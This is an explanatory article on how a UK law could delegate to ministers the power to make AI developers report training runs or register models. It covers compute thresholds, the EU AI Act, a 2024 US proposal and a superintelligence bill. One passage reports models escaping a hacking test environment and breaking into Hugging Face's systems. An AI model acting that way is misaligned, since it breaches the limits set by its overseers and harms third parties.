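# Delegated ministerial powers to require AI developers to report or register models

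## Ministers, regulations and AI developers: the background

A delegated power is a provision in an Act of Parliament that lets a minister or another body make law later, usually through regulations, without a further Act. In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), the proposed powers would let a minister require companies to tell the government when they train a large AI model, or to enter their models on an official register. No such duty is in force in the United Kingdom. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for the companies that build the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. People who want one disagree about how much the bill should leave to ministers.

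### Acts and regulations

An Act begins as a bill, which members of both Houses can amend line by line. For example, on 5 February 2026 Ben Spencer, a shadow technology minister, proposed adding a paragraph to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). It would have required organisations reporting a cyber incident to say whether it involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system. The minister declined the amendment, and Spencer withdrew it.

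Regulations are law, and a person who breaks them can face a fine or prosecution. But a minister writes them, and Parliament can normally accept or reject them but not amend them. Unlike an Act, regulations can be quashed by a court if they go beyond the power that Parliament gave the minister.

Seat belt law is a familiar example of delegated power. The Road Traffic Act 1988 gives the Secretary of State, the minister in charge of the department, a power to make regulations requiring adults to wear seat belts, with whatever exceptions the regulations allow. The Act itself contains no general requirement for adults to wear them. The regulations date from 1993 and contain most of the detailed rules, including an exemption for people delivering goods on trips of 50 metres or less.

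Parliament delegates for mostly practical reasons. Debating time is short, few MPs want to debate technical details, and those details change. If each change of detail needed its own bill, a government could make very few of them, because bills are slow. Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and water, in November 2025. The Commons committee finished amending it in February 2026 and the Lords received it in June, going by the dated versions on UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) page. Peers were still amending it in October.

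The same bill therefore contains many delegated powers. In its memorandum on them, published on the UK Parliament website, the government says they are meant to "future-proof" the legislation by letting ministers use regulations to bring new sectors under the rules, update the security requirements and add supply chain duties. Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* expected any changes to the security requirements to be made this way. Ministers made the existing rules in 2018, as regulations under the Act that gave effect to European Union law in Britain. When the country left the EU, Parliament repealed that Act and with it the power to update the rules, which grew outdated before ministers could get a new bill.

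A department can also use delegation less creditably, by asking Parliament for a power before it has settled its policy and deciding later what to do with it.

Some delegated powers let a minister alter an Act itself. Lawyers call them Henry VIII powers, after a statute of 1539 that gave the king's proclamations the force of an Act. Many uses are modest. For example, until 2007 shops in England and Wales could sell cigarettes to sixteen-year-olds, because an Act of 1933 set the age at sixteen. The Health Act 2006 let the Secretary of State change the age in the 1933 Act by order, an instrument similar to regulations, and the minister raised it to eighteen without a further bill. If an Act required reports on every AI model above a stated size and let a minister change that figure in the Act, that would also be a Henry VIII power. It would not be one if the Act had left the figure to regulations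 from the start, though the minister would have much the same control.

A skeleton bill leaves most of its real content to later regulations. In 2015 the government introduced a Childcare Bill to give working parents in England thirty hours of free childcare a week in term time. The bill specified the thirty hours but left regulations to set out which children and parents would qualify. The House of Lords committee that examines delegated powers complained that the bill contained almost nothing of substance beyond its aim. An AI bill of this type might consist of little more than a sentence requiring "developers of a prescribed description" to supply "prescribed information", where "prescribed" means specified by ministers in later regulations.

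### Training runs and compute

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the model. They feed it text, images or other data, measure how far its output falls from the target, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times. The whole computation is called a training run, and the largest runs use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers then carry out shorter runs to turn the raw model into a usable product or add skills to it, so anyone drafting a reporting law has to decide which of these runs count.

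Compute is the amount of arithmetic that a training run takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The total is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times how long they work. For example, a hypothetical run might use 25,000 chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second after allowing for idle time. Together they would perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, or roughly 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company behind it must then notify the European Commission.

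Lawmakers like training compute as a measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, since they have to book the chips and electricity. Nobody knows at that stage what the model will be able to do, so compute serves as a proxy for ability, though how well it does so is disputed.

A report of a training run could give officials the developer's name, the run's location, size and expected finishing date, and the safety tests the developer plans. The government would mainly gain notice of the run, which has some value because trouble can come before release. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts one such case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, they escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share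 models. A duty that starts only at release does not cover that stage. Officials could hardly have predicted the break-in from a report of the training run, but they would have had a reason to ask how the company meant to contain what it was building.

With a register, officials would know which models exist and who is responsible for them. An entry might hold the developer's name, a British contact to call if a serious fault turned up, the model's version and release date, and whether anyone can download it. The register's usefulness would depend on covering the right developers and on their keeping entries current. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Chinese companies increasingly publish "open-weight" models, whose files anyone can copy and run, and that systems from abroad could spread widely through the British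 economy. A register would miss many of those unless someone in Britain, perhaps the firm that builds a product on the model, had to register them.

### Reporting, registering and licensing

People often use "reporting" for quite different duties. A developer's report on a training run covers something planned or under way, even if nothing has gone wrong, while an incident report is made after something has gone wrong. The government is planning an incident-reporting duty outside AI. Under the scheme in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* announcement, medium and large businesses would have to tell the government whenever criminals lock or steal their data for ransom.

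In that scheme the victim reports. With AI, who reports matters a good deal, because a company attacked by an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) may know nothing about the model behind it. Commenting on government proposals in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they might require only the operators of essential services to report incidents, and not the AI companies. A law must also settle whether near misses count. An agent that tries to steal a password and fails has caused no incident, but its developer might learn as much from the attempt as from a successful theft.

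Registration creates a standing record, much as the keeper of a car must register it and notify a change of address. A developer who must report or register can carry on after submitting the form, and commits an offence only by failing to provide the required information or by lying. Under a licensing scheme, the developer must wait for permission, which the authority can refuse or make subject to conditions. A drafter can easily turn a register into a licensing scheme, whatever its name, by letting officials remove models from it and banning anyone from offering an unregistered model.

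Some proposals go further than licensing. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, would ban AI systems capable of overriding the human authorities that protect national security, and would monitor and restrict the "precursors" that could be used to make one. This monitoring might well involve reports of large training runs, but their purpose would be to support the ban. The bill is a private member's bill without government backing, and few of those become law.

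### The British position since 2024

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney recalled in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025). In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's legislative plans, the government committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers. The speech named no bill and did not specify the requirements, so it did not promise a reporting duty. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he wanted to turn the companies' voluntary safety codes into law and require the companies to release their safety data, after a consultation that was to open "shortly".

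Lord Holmes, a peer who has long campaigned for an AI law, complained in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) that neither the draft AI bill expected by the end of 2024 nor the consultation expected in autumn 2025 had appeared. A new session of Parliament began in May 2026, and Andy Burnham has since become Prime Minister. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, there was still no progress by September, and another King's Speech was not expected before late 2027. Ministers can, however, introduce a bill without announcing it in a King's Speech. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the government would consider binding rules if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported.

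Those voluntary arrangements centre on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 with more than 100 technical specialists. It tests the most advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others before release, by agreement with the companies. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that ministers had been working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to unreleased models, and that AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic had recently chosen not to submit one of its models, Claude Mythos 5.1, for testing before release, and AISI could not legally require it to. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in November that AISI "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither early access to models nor disclosure of incidents.

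Ministers have come closest to compulsion with a clause they tabled for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that regulations and a consultation with industry will follow. Accounts of the clause's breadth differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a very wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Miller, of the security firm HelmGuard, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information once an incident has resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, with near misses left to voluntary reports. Smith and Miller may be stressing different parts of the clause. Under either account, the clause would not require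 developers to report each large training run or register a model.

As of December 2026, no duty to report training runs or register models is in force in Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found no legislative framework for the most advanced AI, and listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps. Burnham has so far only asked the companies to be open about risks, and wants an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

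Some people want an Act to set out the duty, so that MPs and peers decide line by line which developers must report and what they must disclose. Supporters of broad ministerial powers want Parliament to pass one Act and leave the thresholds and forms to regulations, which ministers could revise as the technology changes. Others would give the power to a regulator, perhaps the independent AI authority that Lord Holmes has proposed or an AISI with statutory powers, because they want the rules written by people with technical knowledge and some distance from ministers. The government's present view is that Britain should not compel developers by national law. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, argued in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that the country could lose access to the most advanced models if it did.

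## How a reporting or registration duty is drafted

Suppose an Act provides that "a developer must notify the Secretary of State at least 30 days before beginning a training run above the prescribed size." This sentence establishes who must report, when, and to whom, and leaves the triggering size to regulations. It doesn't cover what the notice must contain, who may see it, what happens if a developer fails to notify, or whether the duty applies to models trained abroad. The drafter has to address each of these in the Act or in regulations.

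British drafters have no fixed rule, but they tend to put provisions that create a burden or an offence in the Act, and leave to regulations those that will need changing or are too detailed to debate. The trigger for a reporting or registration duty fits both descriptions, so it causes much of the argument.

### Who is bound

The Act usually names the class of people who must report, since MPs want to know whom they are burdening. "Developer" can be hard to define because several companies may be involved in one model. A parent company in California may own a model that its London subsidiary designed and trained in a cloud company's data centre, and another firm may then train the finished model further on medical records and sell the result. A drafter can put the duty on the company that directs the training, the one that owns the model or the one that sells it.

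The EU's AI Act uses the word "provider", roughly a person who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. This leaves unclear whether a firm that modifies someone else's model, for example by training it further on medical records, is also a provider. In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission suggested that such a firm becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the firm would need to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The one-third figure is in guidance, so officials can change it without making new law.

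Some duties fall on people who do not make models. The UK Parliament's *Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026) is a private member's bill sponsored by the Conservative MP Damian Hinds. Its long title refers to registering "operators of specified automated online software", and the word "specified" suggests that regulations would set which software is covered.

### The trigger

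Most proposals use a compute threshold, though people dispute how well compute indicates danger. A drafter can write the number into the Act, leave it to regulations, or write it in and give someone the power to change it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in September 2026, takes the last approach. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ "integer or floating-point operations", and the head of a new department would adjust the figure every year.

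Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers of certain companies to notify the government and wait for clearance, but leaves ministers to define those companies in regulations. The regulations list seventeen sensitive sectors, including AI. An AI reporting duty drafted the same way would put the duty in the Act and the FLOP threshold in regulations.

The arithmetic of a threshold is easy. Take a cluster of 50,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Together they perform 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. Dividing 10²⁶ by that rate gives 2 million seconds, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days. It passes 10²⁵ in a tenth of that time. Clusters of other sizes, with the same chips, get there sooner or later:

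| Chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11.6 days | 116 days |
| 50,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 200,000 | 14 hours | 5.8 days |

The word "sustaining" matters because chips spend part of training waiting for data and for each other, so they rarely run at their advertised speed. If each chip in the 50,000-chip cluster had a theoretical speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and the regulations counted that speed, the count would pass 10²⁶ after nine days. A developer can also change the speed of the count by changing number format, because many chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and each calculation counts as one operation either way.

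The law also has to specify which compute counts towards the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a raw model, and another 2 × 10²⁵ in later runs that teach it to write software. No single run reaches 10²⁶, but the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so a 10²⁶ threshold would cover the model only if it were cumulative. The model would then cross it partway through the later runs. The law must also settle whether to count abandoned runs, and the compute that another model used to generate training data. These questions are poorly suited to debate in the Commons, which is probably the best reason for putting at least the counting rules in regulations. That reason applies less well to the threshold itself, which is one number and determines who has to comply.

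### What the notice contains and when it arrives

An Act can list the kinds of information a minister may demand and leave the form to regulations, or it can refer only to "such information as may be prescribed". A list lets Parliament rule out particular demands, such as a demand for a copy of the model itself, which a thief could run without having to train one. Under the open wording, a minister could add that demand later, and Parliament could only accept or reject the regulations as a whole.

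A duty to report a training run before it starts gives officials the earliest notice. They can then ask about security or safety tests while the developer can still change its plans. However, the duty depends on an estimate of the run's compute, which can change. A developer might plan to stop at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, find that the model is still improving, and continue past a 10²⁶ threshold. A duty to report in advance therefore needs a second duty to tell officials promptly when the plan changes.

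A duty that starts when training passes the threshold avoids estimates, but its usefulness depends on the size of the cluster. Under a rule that requires a report within two weeks of passing 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with 50,000 chips would pass the threshold on day 23 and have until day 37 to report. If the run stopped just past the threshold, officials could learn of it two weeks after it ended. If the run continued to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would take about 93 days, and a report filed at the deadline would arrive when the run was 40% complete. With 200,000 chips, the same larger run would take 23 days and the report would be due by day 20. With faster hardware, the deadline could fall after training ends.

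Periodic reports are simplest for developers, who file them with their other paperwork. But a 23-day training run can start and finish between two quarterly reports, so the government may learn of it only after it ends unless the reports also cover planned runs.

Reporting before a training run serves a different purpose from reporting after it, so Parliament could reasonably want to choose between them in the Act. The number of days' notice is easier to leave to regulations.

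### Recipients, secrecy, penalties and reach

The Act normally names the recipient of the information, since a public body needs legal authority to demand it. AISI is part of a government department and was not set up by statute. An Act would therefore probably name the Secretary of State, and AISI's staff could handle the reports in the minister's name.

Developers' reports could be useful to competitors, and to thieves if they reveal where a valuable model is kept. Government departments must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which protects commercially sensitive information only where the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure. However, the Act exempts information absolutely where another law prohibits its disclosure. A drafter who wants developers to be frank will therefore add a prohibition, with exceptions for sharing information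 with the police or allied governments, and perhaps an offence for officials who break it. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, for example, a person who wrongly discloses certain information gathered by the competition authorities can go to prison for up to two years. Developers will want such protections in the Act that delegates the power, where a minister cannot loosen them alone.

Offences and maximum penalties also usually belong in the Act. Parliament sometimes lets ministers create offences, but caps the penalty. The Act that gave effect to EU law in Britain allowed regulations to create new crimes, but none carrying more than two years in prison. Ministers have had more freedom over civil penalties. They set the £17 million maximum for breaches of the 2018 cyber security rules in the regulations themselves. An AI company spending hundreds of millions of pounds on a training run could accept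 a small fine to keep the run secret, so drafters often set the maximum as a share of worldwide turnover.

The Act must set the duty's territorial reach, or at least clearly authorise it, because courts presume that an Act does not govern conduct abroad unless Parliament clearly says otherwise. A British duty limited to training runs in British data centres would cover very little of what the largest American and Chinese developers do. A duty on anyone who offers a model to British customers would cover much more, but it might take effect only when the developer decides to sell in Britain, long after training.

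### The European duty in force

The EU's AI Act is called a "regulation", but it corresponds to a British Act because the European Parliament and the member states' ministers passed it through a full legislative process. It contains both the duty and the compute threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which it is presumed to have if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can amend this threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of business users and the results of capability tests.

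Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks therefore begin when the developer knows the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. If they began only when the model crossed it, a developer training a model to 10²⁶ FLOP on the 50,000-chip cluster would pass 10²⁵ on day 3 and could wait until day 17 to notify, when the run was about 70% complete. Because developers book compute in advance, the Commission's 2025 guidelines expect a provider to estimate the total before its main training run begins.

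When it notifies the Commission, a provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks despite meeting the condition. The provider has to make the case, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. Classification brings further duties, including testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. The developer can continue training while the Commission considers the arguments or reassesses the model.

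The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list is a limited sort of register, since the Act does not require it to include test results or anything about how a model works.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU that place models on the EU market, and they generally have to appoint a representative in the EU. Legislators settled almost every part of the duty in the main text, but they gave the Commission the power to change the compute threshold and, through guidance, considerable influence over how to count compute.

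### The American proposal of 2024

The United States came close to imposing a duty to report training runs without passing an AI statute. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect such reports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) then proposed a standing rule in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President gather information from industry to assess whether it can supply the country's defence.

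Under the proposal, a company would have to report if it conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or if it acquired or controlled a cluster with very fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum speed above 10²⁰ FLOP a second. The choice of theoretical rather than sustained speed can determine who has to report. The 50,000-chip cluster sustains only 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, but if each chip had a theoretical maximum of 2.5 × 10¹⁵, the cluster's would be 1.25 × 10²⁰, and its owner would have to report it even before training anything.

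Companies would report every quarter on their current activities and those planned for the next six months. A 23-day run could therefore escape advance notice only if the company decided on it and finished it between two reports. Once a company had notified the bureau, officials would send it questions about its cyber security, who held the model's files and how the model had performed in tests where people try to make it misbehave. The company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau thought no more than fifteen companies would be over the thresholds at the time.

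Because the power came from the 1950 Act, the Act's penalties applied. A wilful failure to report was punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would have been trivial for the companies concerned, although the prospect of prison might have worried their executives.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the department never made the rule final. Congress never voted on the duty to report training runs, either when one administration proposed it or when the next abandoned it. Speed is the usual argument for a broad existing power, and here the proposal followed the order within eleven months. The same breadth made the policy easy to drop. Repealing a statutory duty would have required another statute, although an unwilling government could still have enforced it weakly.

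### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The draft behind Alex Sobel's bill is the fullest British text with reporting duties of this sort. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill's purpose is a ban, but its reporting duties show how much a bill can leave to a minister even when its drafters have firm views.

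ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines three kinds of "precursor" to superintelligence. Precursor resources, in clause 4, are measurable inputs such as compute. Precursor skills, in clause 5, are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence, and the Home Secretary must specify four of them: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Precursor accelerants, in clause 6, are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely, beginning with AI systems that carry out AI research. The Home Secretary, rather than the technology department, would be in charge in all three cases.

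The register in clause 12 lists companies that supply compute. The Home Secretary may designate a provider, giving priority to those with a significant share of the national supply, and must publish the list and review it every year. A designated provider must keep a record of its customers, the amount of compute each one gets and, as far as the provider knows, its purpose. It must also send the government regular returns showing its total capacity and the share taken by its largest customers. Any provider, designated or not, must report a suspicion that a customer is using its compute to commit an offence under the Act.

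The register does not list models, and developers have no general duty to report a training run. Clause 4 defines "compute" as the capacity of AI hardware, so there is no FLOP threshold for training runs. An official reading the returns might learn that one customer had rented 50,000 chips, but not necessarily the name of the model, when training would finish or what safety tests the developer planned. The draft leaves the frequency of returns to regulations. If ministers chose quarterly returns, a 23-day run could start and finish between two of them.

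Much of this depends on regulations that the Home Secretary "must" make, but the draft Act sets no deadline for them. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but clause 12 would not apply to anything until regulations had specified compute as a precursor resource. The omission looks like an oversight, because the draft does set a six-month deadline for regulations on self-reporting and whistleblowing. The Home Secretary "may", but need not, set the form and frequency of returns, and a minister who never did so would probably receive none.

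Clause 39 then applies the negative procedure to every statutory instrument under the Act unless another clause provides otherwise. Regulations would become or stay law unless one of the Houses voted against them. The main exceptions use the affirmative procedure, which requires the approval of both Houses, though the draft does not specify whether approval must come before the regulations take effect. The powers that matter most to developers and compute providers divide like this:

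| Decision for the minister | Clause | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Specify compute and any further resources | 4 | Negative |
| Add a precursor skill | 5 | Affirmative |
| Add a precursor accelerant | 6 | Affirmative by apparent intention, negative as written |
| Set the form and frequency of compute providers' returns | 12 | Negative |
| Prescribe precautions for developers | 13 | Negative |
| Set the maximum fine for breaching those precautions | 20 | Negative |

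The entry for accelerants comes from a drafting slip. The power to add accelerants is in clause 6(4), but clause 6(5) applies the affirmative procedure to regulations under "subsection (5)", which is a reference to itself. Read literally, adding an accelerant would need no vote. Clause 14 makes it a crime to work intentionally on an accelerant, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, so a minister could extend that offence through the lighter procedure. Courts can correct an obvious slip, but they are cautious when the correction would work against a defendant.

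The precautions in clause 13 raise a similar problem, and here the choice of procedure seems deliberate. The Home Secretary must prescribe steps that developers take to avoid improving the precursor skills, including filtering training data and making sure that training does not reward the wrong behaviour. Anyone who fails to comply without a reasonable excuse commits an offence. Regulations under the negative procedure would therefore define the offence and, under clause 20, set the maximum fine. (Clause 20 also has a faulty cross-reference, which points to a subsection about reviewing the policy instead of the one that creates the offence.) A breach could also help convict a developer of recklessly developing superintelligence, which also carries up to life in prison. Under clause 8, a breach connected to the risk is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

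ControlAI reasonably wants the precautions to be easy to revise, because training methods change quickly. Under its draft, the Home Secretary must lay an assessment before Parliament before making the regulations. The assessment must explain what threats the regulations address, how each precaution should help and why the regulations go no further than necessary. The Home Secretary must then review the assessment at least every six months. MPs would have better information than they usually get with regulations, but still no guaranteed vote. The need for speed also does not explain why the maximum fine should be set in regulations, when clause 17 of the draft gives figures of £18 million and 10% of turnover for its main offences.

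It is also odd that removing a compute provider from the register requires the affirmative procedure, while adding one requires only a notice with reasons. Removing one company from a list does not normally require regulations, and it is unclear what the two Houses would be voting on.

Clause 38 limits the offences to activities in the United Kingdom, defined as those where a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the country. A London laboratory that designed a model and trained it in an American data centre might well meet that definition. A developer that did everything in California would not, even if millions of people in Britain used the result. The compute register would not cover that developer either, since it applies only to those who make compute available in the United Kingdom.

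The bill Sobel introduced may differ in some clauses from the draft ControlAI had already published. He introduced it on 8 September 2026 through a Ten Minute Rule motion (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026), a procedure in which an MP makes a short speech asking for leave to introduce a bill, often before its text is ready. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and Mondaq both quote a definition of superintelligence that refers to a system's "capability" to neutralise the authorities, where the published draft has "capabilities". The change is trivial, but it indicates that someone revised the text, perhaps in other places as well.

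On the day of Sobel's speech, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but had not ruled out narrower measures on national security. Six weeks later, ministers tabled their clause on AI agents. The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's calendar listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills that day. The Commons usually has time to debate only the first one or two, and a single objection can then stop any of the others.

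Sobel's bill appears to have had no debate that day. Its second reading may have been cancelled beforehand, because a standing order published by UK Parliament (2022) requires this if the bill is still unprinted when the House rises on the previous sitting day. Several bills from the 13 November list came up again on 4 December, but UK Parliament's calendar for that day does not include Sobel's.

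### What a register of models would hold

In an early proposal, *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and colleagues (2024) suggested that governments keep national registers of the most advanced models, drawing on the registers governments already use to track powerful products in other industries. A developer would supply a description of the model's architecture (the design of its network), its size, the compute and data used in training, and the results of safety and capability tests. The government would keep sensitive details confidential. Officials would learn much more from such an entry than from the published EU list, which only has to identify the models.

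McKernon and colleagues propose an unusual form of enforcement, relying mainly on barring other businesses from using an unregistered model and much less on fining its developer. This is attractive for a country like Britain, where the developer may be abroad but the bank or hospital using its model is not. It also brings a register closer to a licence, unless registration is automatic once the form is complete. An Act setting up this kind of register would need to make clear that registration is automatic, because a minister with a general power to prescribe "conditions of registration" could otherwise add grounds for refusal.

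The hardest drafting question is probably what counts as one model. Developers release new versions every few months, along with smaller copies and versions adapted for particular tasks. The drafter has to decide whether, for example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 would need its own entry or only an amendment to an earlier one. Requiring an entry for every version would fill the register with near-duplicates and make officials lose sight of the important changes, but requiring one only for new "models" would let a developer keep calling a much more capable system an update. One answer is to require a new entry after a set amount of additional training compute, or after a set improvement on named tests. Either threshold would go out of date, so it probably belongs in regulations. The duty to register, the offence of giving false information and any power to refuse an entry could stay in the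 Act.

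## How Parliament examines delegated powers and regulations

Parliament examines a delegated power when a bill proposes it, and examines the regulations each time a minister uses the power. MPs and peers can amend the bill but not the regulations. If the bill leaves the compute threshold to the Secretary of State, and a minister later proposes 10²⁵ FLOP, an MP who would prefer 3 × 10²⁵ can only vote for or against the minister's figure. Most of Parliament's influence over a reporting duty therefore comes before the regulations are written.

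### When a bill grants the power

A department that brings a bill to Parliament publishes a delegated powers memorandum, which lists every delegated power in the bill and explains why ministers want it and why they chose its procedure. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a good guide to the procedures an AI bill might contain. In its memorandum, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sorts the powers mainly by their effect on companies. Ministers must consult, and win a vote in both Houses, before they put new duties on companies, bring a new sector under the law or let a regulator charge fees. The negative procedure applies to procedural changes, such as the form in which a regulator asks for information, and to increases in the £17 million maximum fine to keep up with inflation.

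On that reasoning, lowering a compute threshold needs a vote because it puts a duty on developers who had none. ControlAI's draft is less strict, since it would let ministers bring its whole compute register into operation under the negative procedure.

The department justifies its powers mainly by the need for speed, arguing that relying on new Acts to answer cyber threats is "so impractical that it could be considered dangerous". That is a reason to have some power to update the rules, but how wide the power should be is a separate question. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee (DPRRC) examines that question. Its *Role of the Committee* says it reports on whether a bill delegates power inappropriately or leaves Parliament too little scrutiny of how ministers use it. The DPRRC considers almost every bill when it reaches the Lords, including private members'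 bills, though the government has to write memoranda only for its own bills.

The DPRRC has no formula for assessing delegated powers. *Parliamentary control and scrutiny*, part of Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, lists three criteria that a joint committee of MPs and peers suggested in 1973: whether the power substantially affects an Act, whether it allows taxation, and whether it is especially important for some other reason, such as creating serious criminal offences. A power to change an AI reporting threshold could meet the first and third. A minister who changes a figure written into the Act is amending the Act, and lowering the figure exposes more people to prosecution if failing to report is a crime.

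In November 2024 the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee criticised the Football Governance Bill, which set up a regulator for English football, for not defining "English football". Ministers meant to specify the competitions later. A bill to regulate "advanced AI developers" that left ministers to define that term would invite the same complaint. The committee also tells departments in its guidance to declare when a bill is a skeleton.

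The Lords Constitution Committee examines the same bills for their effect on the constitution, including how they divide power between ministers and Parliament. Its report on delegation, *The Legislative Process*, recorded a warning from the Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law, a legal research institute, that ministers should not use regulations to make policy choices beyond those in the Act. This principle is sensible but hard to apply to compute thresholds, because identical regulations could either maintain a policy or change it. A minister who lowers the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ because developers now get the same abilities from a tenth of the compute is maintaining the policy, but one who does so to bring in universities and start-ups is adopting a new one.

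Both committees only advise, so a peer who agrees with them has to table an amendment and either persuade the government to accept it or win a vote. Amendments could replace the negative procedure with an affirmative one, require consultation, or make the power expire after five years. For a compute threshold, the most useful amendment is probably a floor. If the Act bars ministers from setting the figure below 10²⁵, Parliament has already limited how far the duty can extend and can scrutinise each later change less closely.

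The DPRRC normally reports once a bill is in the Lords. Most sizeable government bills begin in the Commons, so MPs have usually finished their detailed work before they can read the committee's advice. They see its effects only if the Lords amend the bill and send it back. Ministers tabled the clause on AI agents after the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill had left the Commons, so no Commons committee could examine it line by line.

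### What both Houses can do with regulations

Once the bill becomes an Act, the minister can write regulations and "lay" them, which means formally presenting copies to Parliament. The Act sets the procedure. The government makes roughly 3,500 statutory instruments a year, and Parliament needs to consider only about 1,000 of them, according to the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020). The rest are mostly routine or local.

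Parliament usually cannot amend regulations because it has left the drafting to the minister and kept only the right to approve or annul the result. If the two Houses could rewrite regulations, they would also have to agree on the wording, as they do with a bill, and much of the time saved by delegating would be lost. The House of Lords procedural guide's chapter *Delegated legislation and other matters* mentions two exceptions, the Census Act 1920 and the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers emergencies. Under the Census Act, the two Houses can change parts of the order that sets the census questions. An AI Act could let them change its threshold in the same way, which would be easier than amending most regulations because the threshold is one number.

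Two committees examine the text before the Houses vote. One of them, the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, is made up of MPs and peers and checks the text's legal quality. UK Parliament lists its grounds for reporting an instrument, which include doubt about whether the minister has the power to make it, an unexpected use of the power and defective drafting. If regulations lowered an AI threshold, the committee might ask whether a power to set "the size" of a training run also allows rules on counting abandoned runs. It may not comment on policy, such as whether 10²⁵ is a sensible threshold.

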